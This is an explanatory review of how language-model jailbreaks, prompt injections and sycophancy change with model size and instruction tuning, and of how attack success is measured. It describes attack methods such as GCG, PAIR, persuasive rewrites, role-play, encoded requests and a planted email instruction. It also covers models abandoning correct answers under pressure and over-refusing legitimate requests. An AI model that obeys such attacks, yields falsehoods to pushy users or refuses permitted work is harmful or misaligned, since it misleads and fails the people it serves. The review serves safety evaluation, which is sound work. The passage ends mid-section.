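# How Language Model Failures Change with Scale and Instruction Tuning

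## What a failure profile is and what scale and tuning mean

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it one piece at a time. People use these models to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks, and the ways the models fail depend on how someone puts pressure on them. A model may give up a correct answer when a user objects, produce material that its developer trained it to refuse, or follow an instruction that a stranger hid in a web page. How often each failure happens varies with the model's size, the training it received after it learned to predict text, and the version a company is offering at the time. Whether models become safer as they improve therefore depends on the failure and the kind of improvement.

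### From predicting text to following instructions

A model reads text as tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The model uses the text so far to assign every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In Barolo's example, after the words "The study found that", "participants" might get 8% and "women" 6%, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. During training, the model also predicts the next token, but in existing passages, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the millions or billions of numbers that make it up) to make the token that actually came next more probable.

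A base model has had only this training. It continues whatever text it is given, so it may be as likely to follow a question with another question as with an answer.

Instruction tuning continues training on pairs of instructions and good responses. The model still learns to predict the next token, but Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) point out in *Position* that training adjusts the model based only on its predictions of the response, and that a chat template uses special tokens to separate the user's words from the model's. Developers usually add preference training, in which people or other models compare responses and the algorithm makes the preferred kind more likely.

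Safety training uses the same techniques to teach a model to refuse harmful requests or handle them with care. Companies tend to release models with all of this training combined, and some researchers call the whole combination instruction tuning. That usage can mislead, because a model can learn to follow instructions without learning to refuse any. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that the official instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B, a small open model, complied with about 70% of the requests in a benchmark of harmful requests.

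### Three failures and who causes them

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content it was trained to refuse. For example, a company might train a homework tutor to refuse to write whole essays, and a pupil might get one anyway by asking for a sample of what a lazy classmate would hand in. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes jailbreaks as direct attacks because they come from the person using the system, in this case the pupil.

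In a prompt injection, a third party tries to control the model through text it reads. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise an email from a restaurant. The email contains an instruction for any AI reading it to call the restaurant the best in town, and the assistant does so in its summary. The user didn't ask for this and is often the one harmed. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection and attributes the weakness to a design in which language models receive data and instructions through the same channel, so anyone who controls a document can try to use it to give the model instructions.

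Sycophancy doesn't require an attacker. The user still applies pressure, but usually without meaning to. For example, a user asks for the capital of Australia, the model answers Canberra, the user replies that it is surely Sydney, and the model agrees. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) separates this factual sycophancy, where the claim can be checked, from deference on matters of opinion, where some agreement may be reasonable and a failure is much harder to define.

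### A list of rates in place of one score

A failure profile lists a model's failure rate under each kind of pressure. Each rate is the number of failures divided by the number of trials. An overall score is a weighted average of these rates, w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ, where the r's are the rates and the w's are weights that add up to one. Most researchers who publish an average choose to give every attack or every test case the same weight, without mentioning that choice.

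The figures below are invented. They describe two models with the same average and opposite profiles.

| Kind of pressure | Model A fails | Model B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised token strings | 40% | 10% |
| Persuasive wording | 10% | 40% |
| Instructions hidden in documents | 30% | 20% |
| Objections to a correct answer | 20% | 30% |
| Plain average | 25% | 25% |

A company whose users mostly talk to the model in ordinary language might give persuasive wording half the weight and split the rest evenly. Model A then scores 20% and model B 30%. A company worried about automated attacks could weight the first row heavily and reach the opposite ranking from the same data. The average also depends on which rows it includes. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) tested eight attacks on three models. Under one scoring procedure, the mean success rate was 68.3%, but it dropped to 62.1%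 when the average also included harmful requests sent without any attack.

Real profiles differ about as sharply as the invented ones. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, with two automated methods. In the first, an attacker model searches through many rewordings of a request and continues with those that get furthest. In the second, it rewrites the request once to make it persuasive and gets no feedback. Among attempts that drew a reply, the search succeeded at broadly similar rates against the three models (10.1%, 9.7% and 12.1%), while the success rates for the persuasive rewrite varied much more (3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5%). Running only the search would have missed this difference.

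*SoK* (2025), a survey that tested many attacks under one set-up, recommends publishing both the average and the profile for this reason. But there is no natural point at which to stop dividing a profile's rows. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public prompt injection contest in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 8.5% of attempts overall, but in 16.2% of attempts when it was operating a computer and 8.9% when it was calling software tools. A profile with broad categories can therefore combine two different weaknesses into one rate.

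### Larger, tuned and newer

People who say that "stronger" models fail more or less often may be comparing a larger model with a smaller one, a tuned model with its base model, or a new release with an old one. The differences between the two models depend on which comparison is meant.

Scale can mean the number of parameters, the amount of training text, or the training computation, which grows with both. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, prefer computation as a guide to performance, but warn that it can mislead when comparing different families, because developers balance model size and data differently. Size is easier to study within a family like Pythia, a set of open models with a similar architecture and the same training data and procedure. When Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024), in *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, attacked Pythia models that had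 no special defences, the larger models tended to be more robust, but the trend was weak. Changing the random seed or using a slightly earlier snapshot of the same model could affect robustness more than doubling the model's size, and occasionally more than increasing it tenfold. Comparing one large model with one small one therefore gives poor evidence of a trend, even in a family as closely matched as Pythia.

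Most model families isolate the effect of scale less cleanly. Developers often train small models on the output of large ones, a practice called distillation, and they may tune each size differently. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) reports that a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters resisted persuasion better than the 72-billion-parameter version, by 16.8 percentage points, and presents the result as isolating scale. But it also attributes the smaller model's resistance on one of its datasets to safety alignment, and if that is right, the two models differed in more than size.

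Trends can also reverse as models grow, so extrapolating from small models may give the wrong direction for large ones. McKenzie and colleagues collected 11 tasks that show inverse scaling, meaning that larger models do worse. On some of these tasks, performance improved again in even larger models. On another, which tested whether a model would ignore instructions planted in its input, performance first improved with scale and then declined.

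Comparing a tuned model with its base model at one size keeps the number of parameters fixed but changes almost everything about how the model is used. A base model has no chat template, so researchers have to prompt it differently. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares the two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and it has to give the base version plain text to complete, while the tuned version gets a user's message. Chan and colleagues raise a deeper problem, which is that a base model's wrong answer may not be a failed attempt at a correct one. Textbooks contain wrong answers followed by explanations of why they are wrong, and the model may be continuing a text of that kind. Their argument is about tests of reasoning, but it also applies to any test in which a base model appears to give in to a false suggestion.

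The word "tuned" also covers more than one treatment. De Marez and colleagues use it for the final result of each developer's whole process, because that was the only tuned version available in all six families they studied. Only OLMo 2 had released every intermediate stage at matched sizes. Base models may also have been influenced by tuning indirectly. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that nobody can rule out that recent base models, such as Llama's and Mistral's, learned partly from text written by other language models, some of which had presumably been tuned.

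The best remedy is to follow one set of weights through each stage of training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) did this with 13 snapshots from five lineages and found two forms of sycophancy with separate origins. Every base model already shifted towards an answer that someone asserted in the prompt. Dropping an answer because the user objected afterwards was largely absent from base models but appeared in every tuned one. The effect of tuning on one form therefore can't be inferred from its effect on the other. The effect also varies with model size. Across 56 models, De Marez and colleagues found that tuning could make small models more likely to abandon a correct answer under pressure, but usually made large ones less likely to.

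**Comparing a new release with an old one** controls for the least, though it is the comparison buyers and journalists care about. The new model may differ in size, data, tuning and safety training all at once, and the company rarely says by how much. The product around the model can change too. Barolo notes that a service like ChatGPT adds a fixed system prompt (standing instructions from the company) and safety filters, so a lower failure rate may come from the filter. The attacker can also change. Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, using a newer attacker model, so the results compare pairs of attacker and target. With that caveat, the newest model did worst. Across the two methods combined, attack success rates were 5.76% against Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Fable 5 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1.

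### Two kinds of attack and the common account

Optimisation-based attacks search for a prompt numerically. The attacker chooses a desired output, for instance a reply that opens by agreeing, and a program swaps tokens in the prompt, keeping the swaps that make this output more probable. The resulting strings mostly look like gibberish. The standard example is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which uses the model's gradients to choose the swaps and so needs white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights. Someone attacking a commercial service usually has only black-box access, meaning they can see only the replies. They can still build a string on an open model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the closed one.

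Phrasing-based attacks use readable language, and writing them takes no technical knowledge. They work by framing the request in a particular way, giving a reason to comply, or adding context that makes the request look ordinary.

The two labels conflate how an attacker finds a prompt with how the prompt reads. Automated search can produce fluent text. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes AutoDAN, an optimisation method that generates fluent prompts, and PAIR, in which one language model keeps rewriting a prompt until another complies. NIST notes that an optimiser can also work under a limit on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model, which rules out the most obvious gibberish. The tree search in Franco's study also falls between the two labels.

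According to a common account, as models get stronger, optimisation-based attacks become less effective and phrasing-based attacks more so. This account comes largely from Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024). *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* suggested that stronger models may be easier to persuade, whereas earlier attacks had usually worked better on smaller models. A plausible mechanism is that a model that understands language better may also respond better to a persuasive argument.

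Both halves of the account have some support, but less than it needs. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GCG succeeded less often as size increased, but its three models came from three different families, so they differed in much more than size. Within the Pythia family, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) finds that extra compute generally improved GCG attacks less against larger models on four tasks, while size made hardly any difference on two others. On persuasion, *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested 14 models that grade other models' answers and found that larger graders were not reliably harder to sway. That supports the weaker claim that the weakness persists with size, rather than the claim that it grows.

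The account could be false in several ways. Both kinds of attack might weaken with size once training is held fixed. GCG might fail on newer models mainly because developers trained against it or filtered it out, in which case scale would explain little of the change. Zeng and colleagues suspected added safety measures when GCG strings that worked on GPT-3.5 failed completely on GPT-4. Or fluent text found by search might keep working where gibberish fails, in which case readability would matter more than optimisation. Franco's tests already contradict a strong version of the account, that each new release is easier to persuade than the last. With the same attacker model, persuasion succeeded on 3.00% of requests to Opus 4.8 and on 0.42% of requests to the newer Fable 5.

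## How attack success is measured across unequal models

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attack success rate is usually the share of harmful requests for which the attack worked at least once, rather than the share of attempts that worked. A tester takes, say, 100 requests that a model should refuse, attacks the model with each of them, and has a judge (a person or a program) mark the replies. With one attempt per request, the two shares are equal. With 50 attempts per request, they can differ widely, by an amount that depends on the model.

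### Success within k attempts

Suppose that each attempt on a request succeeds independently with probability p. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 2%, the attacker's chance of success rises from 2% with one attempt to 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, with 50 attempts, even though the attack itself has not improved.

The number of attempts can hide how attack success changes with model size. In an invented example, each attempt succeeds 10% of the time against a small model and 2% against a large one.

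| Attempts per request | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 50 | 99% | 64% |
| 200 | 100% | 98% |

The large model looks five times safer when a test allows one attempt, but the two models look almost equally safe when it allows 200. Both tests are accurate, but they measure the risk from different attackers. One attempt represents someone who asks once, while 200 represents someone who uses a script to try repeatedly.

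Comparing attacks is misleading when one gets many tries per request and the other gets only one. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison on Llama 2 13B in which one attack scored 89% and GCG scored 31%. The first attack drew 392 replies to each request and kept the most harmful-looking one, while GCG got a single reply. If each reply had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed about 98% of the time, so the two scores are weak evidence of which attack is better. The same researchers then sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, with no attack but with the randomness of its replies turned up. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests. In another group's study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on that model, although with a different judge.

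### Why repeated attempts depart from the formula

The formula describes a single request, but test sets mix easy requests with hard ones. Suppose half the requests have a 4% chance of success per attempt and the other half have a 0% chance. The average is still 2%, but the success rate after 50 attempts is about 44% instead of the 64% the formula gives, and it can never pass 50%.

Real test sets have a more gradual spread. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent models up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each of 159 requests, with scrambled letters or odd capitals. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they succeeded on 41% of requests within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. Across many models, the negative logarithm of the success rate fell roughly as a power law, aN^(−b), where N is the number of attempts. Once most requests have succeeded, this quantity is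 close to the share that have not. Under a power law, that share shrinks by a constant fraction with each doubling of the attempts, which is much slower than the independent formula's constant fraction per attempt.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reconciled the two. It confirmed that each request follows the independent formula, and proved that the average follows a power law when enough requests have success probabilities very close to zero. Easy requests succeed in the first few attempts, so the remaining failures are mostly hard requests. Llama 3 8B had no such group of hard requests. Every request succeeded within the budget, and the model's attack success rate rose faster than a power law predicts.

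This makes forecasting from short tests risky. A tester might estimate p for each request from 100 attempts and put it into the formula, but any request that never succeeded then gets p = 0, and the formula predicts that it never will. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found that this method's estimates of the success rate at 1,000 attempts were off by 12 percentage points on average and nearly always too low. Fitting a smooth distribution of probabilities cut the error to 1.7 points. The ranking of attacks also changed with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1 mini, the random-alteration attack started behind a model trained to write adversarial suffixes but was ahead by the fifteenth attempt.

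It is less clear whether weak and strong models follow the same law. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, propose that the share of requests still unbroken after k attempts falls as k^(−ν) × e^(−μk). The first factor is a power law, and the second, exponential factor appears when every attempt has at least some minimum chance of breaking even the best-protected request. Under attack, Llama 3.2 3B departed from the power law in this way, while the stronger GPT-Turbo-4.5 stayed close to it. If that holds generally, a test at a single value of k cannot capture the difference between weak and strong models.

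Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both laws. In tests with 400 requests and up to 10,000 attempts on each, the exponent of the supposed power law drifted from 0.1 to above 2. Biroli attributes the exponential part of the curve to the finite test set, because once attacks have succeeded on all the other requests, the curve follows only the hardest one. The exponential part began earlier in smaller subsets of the requests, as this explanation predicts. The experiments used open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most added noise to the model's internal representation of the text instead of changing the text. The question is open for larger models, and success rates measured at several values of k are safer evidence than extrapolation.

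### Who decides that an attack worked

The simplest way to judge an attack is to search the reply for refusal phrases such as "I cannot help" and count any reply without one as a success. The usual alternative is to have a language model read the request and the reply and score the content. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* applied both methods to the same eight attacks. Translating requests into languages with little training data scored 96.0% with phrase matching, the highest of the eight, but 2.7% with a model as judge, the lowest. The researchers read 50 of the replies from Vicuna, an open 7-billion-parameter model, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* also scored its attacks with two judges.

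Judges that read the answer also make mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human labellers agreed with one automatic judge on only 1,437 of the 6,642 replies it had flagged as harmful. On a balanced subset, four other judges did little better than chance. These were hard cases, because the selection left out the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. But the error rates also varied with the model under test. On replies to unmodified requests, one judge was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of the time for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Smaller models' replies were slightly harder to judge on average, which could by itself make measured attack success vary with model size.

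Chouldechova and colleagues show how. If α is the true success rate, a judge will on average report

measured rate = (share of harmful replies it catches) × α + (share of harmless replies it wrongly flags) × (1 − α).

In their example, two models both have a true attack success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. This happens when the judge catches 90% of the first model's harmful replies and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, but catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% for the second model. Equal overall accuracy is therefore not enough for a fair comparison.

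Repeated attempts magnify the effect of false alarms on the measured success rate. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of replies, an attack with 100 attempts per request will appear to succeed about 63% of the time against a model that never produced anything harmful. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack that relied most on repeated sampling looked the most effective before correction for false alarms and the least effective after it. Biroli had two judges score the same replies. One flagged 4.4% of them, and a human reviewer agreed with 14% of those flags. The other flagged 0.3%, and the reviewer agreed with 79% of its flags.

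Human review helps, but it has to happen before the program stops attacking a request. Hughes and colleagues checked every flagged reply by hand, but their program had already stopped attacking each request at its first flag. When a reviewer overturned that flag, the request counted as unbroken, even though later attempts might have succeeded. They blame this for an apparent ceiling in the results for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. Reviewers also disagree with each other. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) cites an agreement score of 0.823 for one set of human labels, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

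### When the model could not do the task anyway

A model can switch from a correct answer to a wrong one only on questions it first answered correctly. Suppose that, after a user objects, a small model drops from 40 correct answers out of 100 to 30, and a large model drops from 90 to 72. Assume also that no wrong answer becomes right. These results would support three different conclusions.

| Measure | Small model | Large model |
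|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers after the objection | 70% | 28% |
| Correct answers lost, as a share of all questions | 10% | 18% |
| Correct answers lost, as a share of those first answered correctly | 25% | 20% |

The large model looks much better on the first measure because it answered more cases correctly before the attack, and worse on the second because the attack could therefore turn more of its correct answers wrong. The third measure scores only the cases that each model handled correctly before the attack, and it shows a small difference between the models.

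*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advised researchers to report accuracy without an attack and to compare attack success example by example. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) follows similar advice in 1,440 tasks where an attacker plants false claims in a page that the model reads. The four models differed in accuracy on clean pages, but the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time against each of them when it had two tries. In a separate analysis limited to tasks that a model had solved on the clean page, every model still failed on some of them.

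Scoring only the questions that a model first answered correctly leaves two problems. The 40 questions that the small model got right were probably the easier ones, so a fair comparison should use only questions that both models answered correctly, although this drops most of the hard ones. Some of the 40 correct answers may also have been lucky guesses. Asking the same questions again without an objection shows how many answers would have changed anyway.

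Tests of agents can also measure whether the agent still completes the user's task under attack. In *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), one agent completed 50.0% of its tasks without an attack and 31.7% under attack. The attack succeeded in 23 of 60 runs overall, and in 8 of the 19 runs where the agent still finished the task. The numbers are small, but they show that the attack didn't work only when the agent failed the user's task.

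Jailbreak success is harder to correct for competence, because a safety-trained model refuses the plain request, so we can't tell whether it could have answered. The model judge in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* rates a reply from 1 to 5 for how specific it is (s) and how convincing it is (c). Refusals score zero, other replies score (s + c − 2)/8, and any score above 0.5 counts as a successful attack. If a model agrees to help but writes a vague answer, with s = 2 and c = 3, it scores 0.375 and the attack counts as a failure. The same attack would count as a success against a larger model that was equally willing to help but wrote better. If jailbreak success rises with model size, part of the rise could therefore come from better writing.

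Phrase matching has the opposite bias because it counts a small model's muddled reply as a success. The human labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* marked a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the content was wrong. This criterion works well for studying a model's willingness to comply, but poorly for estimating how much harm its answer could do.

### Steps, queries and computation

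To compare different attacks fairly, testers also have to decide whether to give each one the same number of steps (rounds of the attack's own procedure), the same number of queries (replies from the target) or the same amount of computation. Equal steps give GCG far more computation than a template attack, because one step of GCG may run more than a hundred candidate strings through the target before generating a single reply, while a step of a template attack only generates the reply.

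Changing how many replies each attack is allowed can change which one succeeds more often. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests to Vicuna when allowed up to 25 replies, while one that wraps the request in layers of fiction succeeded on 32% when allowed only one. When both were allowed up to five, the rewriting attack succeeded on 16% and the fiction attack on 66%. The rewriting attack was also reduced from five parallel searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

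*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, June 2026) proposes computation as the common unit. The researchers estimate the arithmetic operations needed to run text through a model as 2 × parameters × tokens, and add up the totals for the target, the judge and any model that helps the attacker. They then plot the share of requests on which the attack succeeds against the average computation used, and find how much it takes to succeed on half of them. The study covers ten models and three attacks: GCG, the prompt-rewriting attack PAIR, and JailBroken, which picks from eight fixed templates. Each attack had at most ten steps on each of 200 requests, and the researchers repeated every test with ten random seeds.

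Their results for three sizes of Qwen 2.5, in trillions of operations, were as follows.

| Attack and measure | 0.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, success within ten steps | 99% | 81% | 73% |
| GCG, computation to break half | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 |
| PAIR, success within ten steps | 99% | 97% | 97% |
| PAIR, computation to break half | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 |
| JailBroken, success within ten steps | 99% | 98% | 94% |
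| JailBroken, computation to break half | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 |

Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects well against GCG and poorly against templates that need little computation. The success rates support this, but the computation figures are weaker evidence than they look. GCG's computation rose 20-fold while the model grew about 15-fold, and the computation for each GCG step grows almost in proportion to the target's size. Most of the rise therefore comes from running a bigger model, which leaves only about a third more effort to explain. The template attack's total includes a judge of fixed size, which dampens its rise. Computation is still a sensible measure of an attacker's effort, but it can rise with model size even if the attack succeeds after the same number of steps on every model.

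The study also followed Tulu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, through its training. JailBroken succeeded on every request to the base model, on 50% after training on example responses, on 67% after preference training and on 90% after a last stage that rewarded answers a program could check. The other two attacks, GCG and PAIR, also did worst after the training on example responses. Neither ever broke half the requests at that stage, so the threshold measure couldn't separate them. On a second measure, the average success gained per unit of computation, PAIR scored about seven times higher than GCG.

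Relying on one attack or one average can also mislead. Extra safety training on Qwen3 4B cut PAIR's success from 98% to 75% but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. Against the safety-trained version, the computation JailBroken needed varied about fivefold between kinds of harm. GCG strings built on the smallest Qwen 2.5 model succeeded on 15% of requests to Qwen3 8B, and further steps added little. The main patterns reappeared on a second benchmark, though it shares some requests with the first.

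The study ran GCG for only ten steps, against 500 in the comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, so the results may understate what the attack can do against larger models. A second limitation is that the study relied on a single 8-billion-parameter judge, which was given the rewritten prompt instead of the original request. In the paper's example of a PAIR success, the rewriting had changed the request from pirated downloads to sharing open-source software, and the judge marked the harmless advice that followed as unsafe.

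### Safer because it refuses more

The attack success rate for single attempts is the probability that the model engages with the request multiplied by the probability that its answer is harmful when it does. Suppose model A engages with 50% of attacked requests and gives a harmful answer to 20% of those, for a success rate of 10%. Model B engages with only 20% but gives a harmful answer to 40% of those, for a rate of 8%. Model B looks safer by this measure, but it is twice as likely to give a harmful answer once it engages, so an attacker who finds a framing that it doesn't refuse will do better against it than against model A. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) also treats refusal rate and robustness as different quantities.

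Poorly chosen test requests also distort attack success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests that a benchmark listed as breaking OpenAI's rules on political activity. They judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two plainly allowed. A model that refuses legitimate requests like the last two gets a lower measured attack success rate. Testers can detect this by reporting how often each model engages, how often it does harm when it engages, and how often it refuses harmless requests.

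## What instruction tuning and safety training each change

The tuned version of Mistral 7B showed that a model can learn to follow instructions without learning to refuse many harmful requests. When a larger model fails more often than a smaller one, the cause may be that it follows instructions better, that its refusals haven't improved as much, or both.

### Two explanations for jailbreaks

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why jailbreaks work on models with safety training.

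They call the first "competing objectives." Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harm. These goals usually agree, but an attacker can write a prompt that makes them conflict. One type of attack tells the model to begin its reply with a cheerful agreement. The instruction looks harmless, so the model follows it. Refusals rarely follow such an opening in ordinary text, so the model then tends to give the harmful answer. To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the agreement with a plain greeting, and the attack's success rate against GPT-4 fell from 22% of requests to 6%. Another type of attack forbids the usual words of refusal. It succeeded on 25% of requests, but on none when the researchers reversed the rules to encourage apologies.

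The second explanation is mismatched generalisation. A model learns to read many more kinds of text in pretraining than its safety training covers. It may understand a request in a rare language, an encoding or an odd format that none of its safety examples used, and follow it without recognising it as something to refuse.

Wei and colleagues tested 30 prompts and attack methods on 32 harmful requests taken from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming. They read every reply and marked it as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear. The table gives the share of requests that drew an on-topic answer.

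| Kind of attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Elaborate role-play | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Restrictions on writing style | 69% | 22% | 25% |
| Encoded request | 3% | 34% | 38% |
| Best of 28 attacks for each request | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each of the 32 requests accounts for about three percentage points, so only large differences are informative. The role-play attack never succeeded on Claude, probably because Claude was trained against that particular attack, since it refused even a harmless request inside the same role-play. Other attacks still worked on Claude, including one that combined several simple techniques and succeeded on 84% of requests.

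Wei and colleagues could confirm their explanations only indirectly, because the models were closed and they couldn't check what the safety training had covered. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still says the reasons for particular failures are poorly understood, and tries to refine the two explanations by mapping which domains of language each part of training covers. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports support for mismatched generalisation from attacks that combine techniques a model can resist individually.

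### What the explanations predict for larger models

Wei and colleagues trace competing objectives to the quantity that developers maximise in training. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that follows instructions, it was roughly

reward for the reply − β × distance from the starting model + γ × skill at predicting ordinary text.

The last two terms help the model keep its general abilities, but they also preserve the habits that an attacker exploits. A simplified case shows how. Leave out the third term, and suppose that all refusals earn one reward and all harmful answers a lower one. The best model under this rule satisfies

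odds of refusing after training = odds of refusing before training × e^(reward gap ÷ β).

Suppose training multiplies the odds of refusal by 1,000. If the starting model refuses a plain harmful request with odds of 1 to 10, training raises the odds to 100 to 1, and the model refuses 99% of the time. Now suppose an attack makes refusal much less natural, lowering the starting odds to 1 to 10,000. The same training then raises the odds to only 1 to 10, and the model refuses 9% of the time.

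Model size doesn't appear in this formula, but it could affect both factors. A larger model follows the context of a prompt more closely, so the attack may push the starting odds down further. But if the developer also uses a larger model to assign the rewards, that model may recognise the harm behind the framing and keep the reward gap wide. If competing objectives cause the weakness, it should therefore persist as models grow, but it could get better or worse. Wei and colleagues note that the same principles worked on GPT-3 and GPT-4, although some prompts needed changes.

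Under mismatched generalisation, a model learns to read more kinds of input as it improves, but it refuses harmful requests in those forms only if safety training generalises equally well or developers extend it, for example through adversarial training. This leads to a more definite prediction, that the success rate of any one disguise should start low, rise once models can read it, and fall if safety training catches up. The encoded requests show the first two steps. GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies to them were unclear 91% of the time, while GPT-4 either answered or refused every one. Catching up is harder when disguises are combined, because ten disguises make 45 possible pairs. Wei and colleagues conclude that safety mechanisms need to be as capable as the model they protect, since a filter has to decode a message before it can flag it.

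The GPT comparison is presented as an effect of scale. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4's size and gave it extensive safety training, so the comparison is between two releases and doesn't isolate scale. It also only partly fits the common account, because role-play in ordinary language became less effective on the newer model while encoded requests became more effective.

### Red-teaming at three sizes

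An earlier Anthropic experiment separated size from training more cleanly. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, had 324 US crowdworkers try to talk models into harmful replies, and collected 38,961 attacks. The models had 2.7, 13 or 52 billion parameters, and there were four types at each size:

- a plain model, which saw one sample conversation so that it would behave like an assistant
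- a prompted model, which saw 14 sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant
- a rejection sampling model, which wrote 16 replies and offered the two that a separate preference model rated least harmful
- a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to write replies that the preference model rated highly.

Only the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew. The other three types showed a flat trend. The rejection sampling models were the hardest to attack overall, although the RLHF model matched them at 52 billion parameters. The researchers thought rejection sampling did well partly because it tended to produce evasive replies. The 14 sample conversations made little difference, even though they had reduced toxic replies in earlier tests with fixed prompts.

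The RLHF trend is uncertain because it appears in the preference model's score for the worst reply in each conversation, and the RLHF models were trained to maximise this kind of score. The crowdworkers' ratings of their own success showed no clear trend with model size, but those ratings were noisy. When four people rated the same conversations, their agreement was only 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

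Each RLHF model also learned from a preference model of the same size, so the source of the safety signal grew too. We therefore can't infer from this result what would happen if a developer enlarged a model without changing its safety training. In informal tests, Ganguli and colleagues also got offensive replies from the RLHF model by asking it to play a malevolent character. They attributed this to the model's helpfulness, an explanation similar to the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues later proposed.

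### Larger models that copy bad examples

Mo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *How Trustworthy are Open-Source LLMs?*, found that among models without safety training, larger ones failed more often under attack. Their attack prompts the model with a short scripted conversation in which an assistant behaves badly and explains why, followed by a similar case. They tested eight kinds of failure, including toxic text, stereotypes, false answers, sycophancy and leaks of personal details. In every series with more than one size (Vicuna, MPT, Falcon and Llama 2), the average attack success rate of the base models rose with size. Llama 2 did best of the five series on general language tasks but had the highest average failure rate.

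On average, the instruction-tuned versions of Falcon and Mistral failed more often than their base models, while the chat versions of MPT and Llama 2 failed less often. Mo and colleagues attribute this difference to the developers' aims. Mistral's version had no added moderation, and Falcon's mainly emphasised following instructions. MPT's tuning data included human preferences about harmless replies, and Llama 2's chat version went through repeated rounds of safety training.

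A simpler possible explanation for the rise with size is that larger models are better at learning from examples in a prompt. Base models are trained only to continue text, so they are doing what they were trained to do when they copy a bad example. In the privacy test, a model "fails" by correctly finding a phone number in the prompt. Across all 19 models, the attack succeeded more than 96% of the time on five of the eight tests, so most of the variation in the average must come from the other three, which cover toxic text, false answers and unfair predictions about people's income.

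The evidence on tuning is suggestive but limited. It comes from four model series by four developers, whose tuning data differed in many ways besides the amount of safety training. Vicuna is classed as a base model in the study but is itself a tuned chatbot, and Mistral came in only one size.

### From no answer to a wrong answer

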